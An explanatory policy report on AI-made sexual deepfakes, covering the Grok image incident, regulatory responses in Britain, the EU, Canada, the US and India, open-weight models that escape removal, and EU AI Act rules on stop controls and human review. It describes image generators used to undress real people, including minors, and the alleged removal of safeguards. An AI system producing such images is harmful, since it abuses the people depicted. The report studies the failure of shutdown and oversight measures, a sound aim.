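The published estimates differ partly because researchers counted different things. AI Forensics, a non-profit, analysed a sample of more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half contained people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. These figures don't establish how many of the people were real or had consented.

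The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another non-profit, estimated from a random sample of Grok's images that it had made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports gave lower figures of 1.8 million images since 29 December and more than 6,000 an hour. These two lower figures are consistent with each other, since 1.8 million over eleven days is about 6,800 an hour.

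Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, described the figure for children as "at least" 23,000. The method does not support "at least", because an estimate from a sample can be too high as well as too low. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the exact volume, but concluded that such images were present and noted that the companies had not denied it.

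X Corp. gave a far smaller figure of 126 posts, which it had removed by 6 March after reports from users in Canada. This is consistent with the estimates because it covers only one country and only images that users reported. Many of the people depicted may never have known an image existed. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar figure for its app and website.

AI Forensics also provided the best public evidence that the limits had some effect. By 13–14 January, close to 10% of the images it sampled showed people in minimal clothing, down from more than half. Most of the drop probably came before the wider restrictions of 14 January, which suggests the limits on @Grok a week earlier helped. Account suspensions and the public outcry may also have contributed.

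### Illustration: the harm that a stop leaves behind

Suppose an AI system publishes 10,000 items an hour, one in every 1,000 is harmful, and the operator stops the system after six hours. These are invented numbers. The calculation is:

10,000 items an hour × 1/1,000 × 6 hours = 60 harmful items

Switching off the feature does not remove those 60, so someone still has to find them and take them down. Response time should be counted from the first harmful item, which may appear long before the first complaint.

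Slowing the system can help while its operator decides what to do. If the operator cut output to 1,000 items an hour after the first hour, the system would produce 10 harmful items in the first hour and one in each of the next five, or 15 in total. An operator might slow the system temporarily on evidence too weak to justify stopping it.

Human approval could in principle prevent all 60, but if each check took 20 seconds, 10,000 items an hour would keep about 56 reviewers busy without a break. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites.

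The same calculation gives a rough idea of the effect of the delay in Grok's case. At a constant 6,000 sexualised images an hour, Grok would have produced nearly 1.6 million in the eleven days from 28 December to 8 January, though the real rate rose and fell. This estimate also leaves out how many people saw each image, and one widely shared picture can do more damage than hundreds that nobody opens.

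### What regulators have done

Regulators in several countries opened inquiries in January and February, but the main British and EU cases were still undecided in early December.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new limits "a welcome development" but said it would keep investigating to find out what had gone wrong.

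The three versions of Grok soon caused a legal problem. On 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom could investigate how X handled images on its network, but the law restricted what it could do about a standalone chatbot. Later that month Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok on X from accounts it controlled. This kind of audit is useful because the regulator doesn't have to rely on what the company says about its safeguards.

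Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the status of the case as of 14 October. Ofcom had found that some accounts could view pornography without proof of age. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the child-safety part of the case without a finding and concentrated on X's duties regarding illegal content. It has not yet issued a provisional decision, which would come before any fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but it regards this as a major intervention because it would affect everyone else who uses the service.

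On 11 June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. He rejected the companies' argument that users were responsible for the images they requested, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He also considered that the companies had taken too long, more than ten days, to introduce technical limits.

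The commissioner's main recommendation was close to a kill switch for one function. He wanted the companies to suspend Grok Imagine on all their products immediately, and restore it only after showing that their safeguards could prevent sexualised deepfakes. They refused, saying their new safeguards made a suspension unnecessary, but accepted his other recommendations, including annual audits by an independent third party. He could not force them to go further, as JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) explains, so the function stayed on.

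The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle reported on 3 December that the investigation still had no outcome. X had published three annual risk reports, but none assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of the service or a related system. If the Commission accepts X's narrower reading, other platforms could also leave their AI tools out of their reports.

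Ireland's data protection authority opened its own inquiry into X in February. Jeremy Godfrey, who chairs the country's media regulator, told a parliamentary committee that his organisation could not order content to be taken down immediately, according to RTÉ's *Media regulator suggests tougher laws for AI deepfakes*.

In the United States, California announced an investigation in January, and Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns both companies, on 23 November. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The states want court orders against the alleged violations, and Popular AI notes that the wording of those orders would determine how freely the company's engineers could choose the fix. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful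 violation and Oregon up to $25,000, so the totals would depend on how the courts count violations.

According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia's complaint alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that weak protection was "not a failure but a feature". This is a more serious accusation than slowness. X's safety team replied that it prohibits such images, that users deliberately got around its safeguards and that it has since tightened them. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations, but if they are true, the companies had a commercial reason not to switch the function off.

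### The EU ban on intimate-image systems

In his evidence to the Irish committee, Godfrey suggested that the EU should ban AI systems that can make intimate images of real people without their consent. He said that Irish law at the time made it a crime for a person to use a system this way, but not for a company to deploy it. EU legislators adopted a ban on 8 July 2026 in a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

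The ban covers selling such a system in the EU, putting it into service and using it. It applies when a system makes or alters lifelike pictures, video or sound that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict the person in explicit sexual activity, without that person's express consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Faisal, 2026: *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

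An app that exists only to undress people in photographs is plainly illegal under these rules. A general image editor such as Grok Imagine is a harder case. Providers may not put AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making this material, such as safer prompt design or abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The dispute will therefore be over what counts as adequate. X and xAI had the same argument with the Canadian commissioner, who acknowledged their layers of safeguards but wanted proof that they worked. European authorities can impose a large fine if they find the safeguards inadequate, which the commissioner cannot do.

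The ban requires protection before a system reaches the public, so it doesn't depend on an operator noticing harm and deciding to act. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU sets no fixed deadline for removing images already in circulation, whereas the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found live manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which placed links to undressing tools beside a politician's biography or portrait. A gateway site doesn't have to run an AI system itself, so they want the ban to cover such sites explicitly. They also note that most of the harm comes from small sites, often based outside the EU, while the strongest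 European duties apply to the largest platforms.

The Commission has started with the companies it can reach most easily. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep sexualised deepfake apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). It is too early to judge the law, but blocking those sites will probably require help from hosting companies, payment firms and search engines as well as the app stores.

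## Open-weight models and copied files that a shutdown does not reach

Many undressing sites can run an open-weight model, so they do not depend on a company like xAI that could switch the function off. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, usually through a hosting site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, as a file that anyone can download and use.

The strongest objection to kill switches is that they don't reach open-weight models, which users can download. A company can stop a model it hosts because every request passes through its computers. A downloaded model runs on the user's machine and never needs to contact the developer again. The user can remove its filters, train it further and pass on copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Developers also can't make users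 install a fix.

Human review fails for the same reason. A developer can build an approval step into the software, but the person running it can delete the step or approve everything. Developers often ask for contact details and acceptance of a usage policy before a download. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can record who obtained the model but cannot control what they do with it.

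Files made with a downloaded model can outlast the copy of the model that produced them. If someone fakes a recording of a mayor admitting to fraud, people who saved the recording can keep sharing it after the police seize the computer that made it.

Representative Ted Lieu said in August that his AI Kill Switch Act, as currently written, would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem", according to his office. California's earlier SB 1047 also excluded copies beyond the developer's control.

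### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The AI company Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, with funding from Stability AI. The model was trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that the collection included hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit behind it, withdrew its datasets on the eve of the report, according to Fortune (2023). Withdrawing the data did not change models already trained on it.

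Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. In August 2024 two safety specialists asked the site why it still hosted the model, which users had downloaded more than 6 million times in the previous month. The model then disappeared, as they recounted in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which did not reply. According to the page of a later re-upload on Hugging Face, Runway took the original down. Civitai kept its copy, along with hundreds of models derived from it, and said it would act only on evidence of misuse.

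By 7 September a community account on Hugging Face was offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 again. A user complained on the site's forum that the original had vanished, and a reply recommended this copy as having "the same content". *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that, months later, the model was still being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. That is about half the earlier figure, so the removal may have reduced use, but people were also moving to newer models.

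The case is good evidence that deleting one page doesn't withdraw a model. It is weaker evidence that hosting sites can't limit a model's spread, because neither site tried to keep this one off. Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies by comparing files.

### Models made to depict real people

Most people adapt an existing image model rather than build one from scratch. They often use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that changes what the model produces. A LoRA can make a general image model reproduce one person's face, and it circulates separately from the model it modifies.

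Hawkins and his colleagues at Oxford counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" between November 2022 and December 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, and four in five were LoRAs. The researchers also examined the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women.

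For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models, so they had to infer each one's purpose from its description. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer carried "nude". But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit words. The study is therefore a better measure of how many tools could imitate real people than of how much abuse they caused.

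For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 3,661 threads from a 4chan board where users ask strangers to make sexual images, covering 41 days up to 8 March 2026. They used automatic detectors to identify 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. About 56% depicted people who were not public figures.

That percentage is approximate, since the software that separated celebrities from everyone else correctly classified 88 of 100 test images. But another study of the same board also found that most requests seemed to be about private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

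Open-weight models produced much of this material. Cui and colleagues attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos to another open model, Wan. These figures are based on a commercial detector's estimates of the most likely source, and they exclude photographs in which AI altered only the clothing.

The study also measured whether models remained available after removal. Users had shared links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit, nearly all through one archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archived models (roughly 900) at least once, yet people could still download them.

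### What the hosting sites have changed

Civitai began by restricting requests. Users could post "bounties", which offered payment for a model or image they wanted, and in August 2024 the site banned bounties for depictions of real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 sought depictions of real people, 24 of them explicit. Such requests continued after the ban, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote up their results.

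Civitai went further in May 2025 and banned all models designed to reproduce real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. It had already lost its card payment processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The Oxford Internet Institute said that all of the roughly 35,000 deepfake models its researchers had studied would be removed. Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted celebrity and pornographic models under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

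Civitai's users had started saving the models before the ban took effect. By July 2025 they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers counted, so the ban probably made many models harder to find. Hugging Face removed some of the re-uploaded tools after press reports but still hosted many others a year later, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

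Hugging Face also runs models for its users through "Spaces", which let people try a model in a web browser without installing anything. Even if the weights are open, Hugging Face supplies the computing power, so it can switch off a Space much as xAI could switch off image editing in Grok.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for AI Forensics, tested these tools' safeguards. Bouchaud took up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked what users submitted. He also asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did.

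To find out what people wanted from such tools, he set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor. An AI model sorted the requests, with manual checks on only some of them, and it is unclear how many of the pictures showed real people.

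Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without the subject's consent. In August AI Forensics (2026) reported building a prototype that automatically found Hugging Face Spaces capable of making such images. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) had already published a letter questioning what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

### Enforcement without recalling every copy

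Supporters of enforcement reply that a law can work without reaching every copy, because it can target the businesses most users depend on, including hosting sites, app stores, payment firms and large social networks. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, recommends stricter rules for payment processors, model hosts and file-sharing services because they are essential to distributing the tools.

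The 4chan study lends some support to this approach. Most people who requested images there lacked the skill to make them and relied on a small group of active producers. If app stores and hosting sites removed the easy-to-use tools, many casual users might give up, but the removal would have little effect on the producers, who already have copies of the models.

Britain has made it a crime to create or supply some of these tools. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the offence for child abuse image generators covers only programs made with the intention of producing such material, which excludes general image models that are merely capable of it. However, Mai and colleagues note that there is no settled technical test for whether a model is specialised for abuse. Minnesota's law is instead based on what a service does. It prohibits the owner of a website or program from letting users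 undress an identifiable person in images, unless the tool demands substantial skill from the user. A one-click website would clearly fall under that law, while software that takes expertise to set up might not.

Closing one large site can move its users elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, comparing each site's deepfake section with a mix of its other adult sections, weighted to match the deepfake section's earlier trend. After the two events, one site's deepfake section had about 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and 4chan's request board had about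 3,294 more.

The study concludes that activity moved between sites and did not fall. That is plausible, but the estimates don't isolate the effect of the law. The increase on the first site began in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. The study also didn't measure the total number of deepfakes across the internet. It does show that the threat of a new law and the loss of a major site were not enough to reduce posting on these three sites.

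### The Take It Down Act's 48-hour duty

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It does not criminalise making or possessing them. It also requires platforms that mainly carry users' posts to remove such images on request, in four steps:

1. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request. It identifies the image, helps the platform find it and states in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication.
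2. The platform checks that the request is valid. The regulator suggests giving each request a number and keeping the victim informed.
3. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform removes the image.
4. Within the same 48 hours, it makes reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of.

The fourth step only partly addresses the problem of copies. The law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. A cropped or recoloured version may not count as identical, so the victim might have to send another request. Each platform is responsible only for its own service, and the duty does not cover email or files on someone's computer.

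The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. A violation can cost a platform up to $53,088, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

A day later the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offered undressing tools, saying they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests under the criminal part of the Act. These early steps show that some companies were unprepared, but not how often platforms meet the deadline once they receive a request.

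Wrongful removal is harder to measure, because a person whose lawful post disappears may never learn who complained. The Act gives platforms a reason to remove too much, since they risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but are protected from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. Unlike US copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest its removal.

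This could affect journalism. If a newspaper posts a photograph of a nude protest on a social network and someone in it requests its removal, a moderator has two days to decide whether the duty covers the image, and deleting it is safer for the network. The newspaper's own website is mostly outside the duty because its editors select what appears there.

### India's rules on synthetic content

Amendments to India's Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover a much wider range of AI-made material. The Week reported that the government's draft defined "synthetically generated information" and would have required labels. The rules apply to a fake video at several stages.

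The service used to make the video must label it and embed metadata (descriptive data stored in the file). When the user uploads the video to a large social network, the network must ask whether it is synthetic, take reasonable technical steps to check the answer and label it if needed. If a court or authorised government body orders the video's removal, the platform has three hours to comply, down from 36 under the previous rules. For complaints about intimate images, the limit is two hours.

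Someone using a downloaded model can avoid the first of these steps by leaving out the label and metadata. The platform's own check may still catch the video, but it has to recognise synthetic material without them. Private copies remain out of reach, as they do under the American law.

Three hours is also very little time for human review. An Indian parliamentary committee wanted AI to flag suspicious content and people to judge it, according to The Week. A platform that receives an order at three in the morning may have no one on duty who speaks the language of the video or knows the politician in it. It would probably remove the video first and review the order later, if at all. Quick removal limits the spread of a convincing fake, but a mistaken order could take down a true report just as quickly, perhaps on the last day of an election campaign.

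### Shutdown controls in data centres and chips

Other proposals, including a 2026 amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would put the shutdown control in the equipment that runs AI. A control in a data centre could let the authorities order its operator to stop certain work or cut the power. A control in a chip could stop it from running AI models if its licence expires without being renewed. In principle, either could stop an open-weight model without the developer's help.

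Neither kill switches nor human review would do much about fake images made at home. Cui and colleagues report that SDXL, a popular version of Stable Diffusion, needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. The video model Wan 2.1 needs 24 gigabytes, which many users lack but an expensive home computer can provide. According to a guide that circulated on 4chan, its method cut the time to make one clip on consumer hardware from 50 minutes to five.

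A data-centre control would be more effective against online undressing services. Bouchaud and Semenzin observe that people usually make these images on cloud services rather than their own computers. But shutting down a data centre would also cut off its other customers, which might include newspapers. The hosting company could instead remove only the offending app.

Controls in consumer chips would also not affect the graphics cards already in people's homes, which will keep working for years. A new chip would need to distinguish an AI-made fake from a video game or a film edit, although all involve similar calculations. If it couldn't, the authorities would have to license home computers generally, which would be a very intrusive way to stop a small share of their owners.

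Data-centre controls could be more useful before developers release a model's weights. Developers train large models on thousands of chips in a few places, and an order could stop the training or delay the release. After release, the same order would stop only the copies running in data centres.

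## European Union rules on stop controls and human review

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to have a stop control for the people who supervise them in use. Most tools that generate text, images or speech for the public fall outside that class. A separate article of the Act lets publishers of AI-written news either have a person review a text or label it as AI-generated.

### What Article 14 requires

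Article 14 is the Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider (the company that develops and supplies a system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who supervise it for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
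- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- step in while it is running, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

The stop must halt the system "in a safe state", meaning one in which it does no further harm, though the article does not define the phrase. A sudden halt isn't always safe. If a chatbot for voters stopped halfway through a sentence about identity documents, someone might read only "you cannot vote" and stay at home. A safe halt would presumably also cancel any messages waiting to go out. The supervisor must be able to reverse output already sent, where appropriate, but the article does not require anyone to retrieve copies.

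The deployer's own staff can use this control to stop the system when they see a reason to. It requires no government order or incident, unlike the emergency power in the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act. The provider can build the control into the product, tell the deployer what measures to put in place, or do both.

Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to monitor a system and intervene, not that they approve each output before it is used. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control. Legislators were therefore willing to require strict human approval, but they did not require it for media.

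### Why most media tools are not high-risk

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, toys and vehicles, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes hiring and credit scoring and, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), some uses in biometrics and education.

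The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include writing articles, generating pictures or cloning voices. The Act will therefore require a stop control in software that ranks a newspaper's job applicants, but not in software that writes its front page.

The entry closest to media is point 8(b), which covers systems meant to sway the result of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. It excludes systems whose output people don't encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign. According to the Act's own explanation, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, the entry is meant to protect the right to vote from "undue external interference".

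In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on how to read the list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), it makes no difference whether the system succeeds in influencing anyone, or whether a party or an advocacy group uses it. Discouraging people from voting counts as well as changing their choice. The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

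| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that targets political adverts at voters | Yes | Its purpose is to influence their opinions |
| Chatbot that argues for a candidate | Yes | It tries to persuade voters directly |
| Quiz that matches voters with parties | Yes | Its recommendations can steer their choice |
| Tool that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver | No | It only helps to prepare campaign material |
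| Social media feed that includes some political posts | No | Any influence is incidental |
| Chatbot that gives only neutral voting information | No | It isn't meant to influence the vote |

The slogan example leaves a wide gap, because a tool is not high-risk if its output goes to party staff rather than directly to voters. The same reasoning would probably exclude a video generator from the high-risk category if campaign staff posted the clips themselves, although voters would still see them.

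The Commission expects the entry not to cover media outlets in many cases, unless a party runs the outlet or the outlet offers voting advice. A newspaper that used an AI quiz on its site to match readers with parties would therefore need a system with Article 14 controls. A quiz with fixed scoring might not need those controls, because it may not count as AI.

The entry also does little about covert interference. The Commission treats the high-risk rules as product safety rules for systems that people use legitimately, and leaves election manipulation to other laws, including the Digital Services Act and the EU's rules on political advertising.

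The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a critique by a non-governmental organisation, welcomes the examples but finds the position of general chatbots unclear. The draft excludes chatbots with "sufficient safeguards", such as refusing to give voting advice. This implies that a chatbot without them could be high-risk, but the Commission does not state that as a rule. The group also wants the guidelines to cover recommender systems tuned to promote or suppress election content. It expects the final version by the end of 2026.

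The point about chatbots is probably more important, because many voters who will never open a party's chatbot may well ask the assistant on their phone whom to vote for.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in the July package that also banned intimate-image systems. The rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

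The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attribute the trouble mainly to delays in technical standards and in the national bodies that would check compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The December 2027 date still stood in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

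The requirements will apply to an Annex III system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could launch a persuasive election chatbot in November 2027 and legally run it for years without a stop button. Developers update chatbots often, so the exemption may be short, but that depends on which updates count as substantial.

### A label or a review

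Article 50(4) took effect on 2 August 2026. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

On 20 July, the European Commission explained how it interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, courts, health, consumer safety and cultural developments that people might debate. One of its examples is an AI summary on a newspaper's website of a news article about a town council's decision, which is almost exactly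 like the library summary that went wrong at the regional newspaper.

A news summary that a chatbot generates for a single user does not count as published. The text rule may therefore not cover a button like Rappler's, which generates a new summary for each reader who clicks it, even if thousands of people click it.

The article does not require human review, but it exempts reviewed text from labelling. A website may publish 500 AI-written pieces a day that nobody has read, as long as each one is clearly labelled. Publishers have more incentive to review if they expect a label to put off many readers, and a publisher that relies on search traffic may not care.

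A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a local publisher with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### Deepfakes get no such exemption

A deployer must disclose a deepfake even if an editor has reviewed it. For example, a newspaper can print an AI-written script about the national budget as an article without a label if its politics editor has reviewed it. But if the paper has AI read the same script in a clone of its podcast presenter's voice, it must disclose this to listeners, because the Commission counts that kind of recording as a deepfake.

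Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone and the subject doesn't exist. A realistic picture of a flood that never happened counts, because such a flood could have happened. Colour correction and noise reduction do not usually turn a photograph into a deepfake, but a substantial AI change to the background of a news picture may.

The best reason for treating text differently from recordings is probably that review can correct a false sentence but can't make a synthetic recording real.

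Makers of films, satire and other evidently creative works must still disclose deepfakes, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the credits. News organisations can't use this option for their reporting, and the ordinary rule applies to videos that both inform and entertain.

The largest gap in the labelling duty is personal use. The duty applies only to deployers, and a person who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, even if they post the result on social media. Someone who fakes a candidate's speech on their own initiative may therefore have no duty under this article to label it, though other laws may apply. The tool's provider must still add a machine-readable mark, but viewers can't see it.

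### What counts as review

Under the Commission's standard, human review requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Editorial control requires a responsible editor with real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the spelling, keeping an editorial policy on file, running an automated check or approving the text at a glance is not enough.

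Someone must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Readers should be able to find out easily who that is and how to contact them.

The Commission sets no minimum time for a review. It also doesn't address whether an editor may check only a sample of texts, although its wording suggests that each text needs its own check.

Suppose the regional newspaper's AI tool again writes that the library has closed, but the council has not voted yet. The local government editor compares the summary with the reporter's article and the council's agenda. She corrects the sentence, confirms the date of the vote and approves the text. The publishing company holds editorial responsibility and gives its contact details on the site. These steps meet the requirements for human review and editorial responsibility, so the newspaper can publish the summary without a label.

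The next day the editor is short of time. A second AI system compares a new summary with its source article and finds no problems, and she fixes a comma and approves it. This review is not enough for the newspaper to publish the summary without a label. It closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, in which an AI system reviews and edits AI-written articles and a person checks only the grammar. The newspaper must either label the summary or have someone check the facts before publishing it.

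The summary that nobody checked would need a label even if it were entirely accurate. A newspaper would probably keep the exemption if its editor checked the facts conscientiously but missed an error.

A publisher can also lose the exemption after a proper review. The Commission treats a text that AI modifies, supplements or reformulates after sign-off as AI-generated, and any substantive change ends the exemption. If an AI tool shortened the approved library summary for phones, the newspaper would have to label the short version or have a person review it again. A tool that only corrected spelling would presumably not affect the exemption, but one that cuts three sentences to one can easily change "may close" to "will close". Newsrooms that use AI for headlines, translations or alerts therefore need a human check after the last AI step to keep the exemption.

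Apple's news summaries also reworded text that editors had approved. This rule probably would not have required anyone to label the summaries, because the publishers did not control the tool and each summary appeared on one person's phone.

### What records publishers must keep

Publishers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has endorsed the Code as adequate, and companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

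The Code's commitment on human review asks little of established media companies. If they already follow editorial standards and fall under media regulation, they can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories, such as a company that publishes articles about diet and disease, must have a policy that covers at least two matters:

- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
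- the procedures and staff that ensure a proper review before publication

The Code expressly does not require anyone to document individual reviews. A regulator who suspected that nobody had read an article could ask for the policy and find nothing wrong with it. The newspaper's software might show who pressed "approve" and when, but not whether that person had checked any facts. Anyone can complain to the national authority, but readers would seldom know they had reason to, since exempt text carries no sign that AI wrote it.

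There are good reasons not to demand a full log. A newsroom may publish hundreds of items a day, and detailed notes on how an editor verified a story could expose a confidential source. Under the Code, the commitment must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources. A short internal note of who checked an AI-written text, and against which documents, would take much less work than a full log and would give a publisher some evidence if a regulator challenged the exemption.

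### Keeping labels attached

The Code also encourages signatories to work with the publishers, platforms and retailers that distribute their content, so that the label stays on until the content reaches the audience. This is a best-effort measure, and the Code defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. Signatories do, however, commit to placing the label in the content itself, or in an overlay that looks to the viewer like part of it.

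Companies that only pass on other people's AI content have weaker duties. Such a platform or broadcaster is not a deployer, so Article 50(4) does not bind it, though the European Commission "strongly" encourages it to preserve labels. The Digital Services Act may also require very large platforms to mark deceptive images and recordings.

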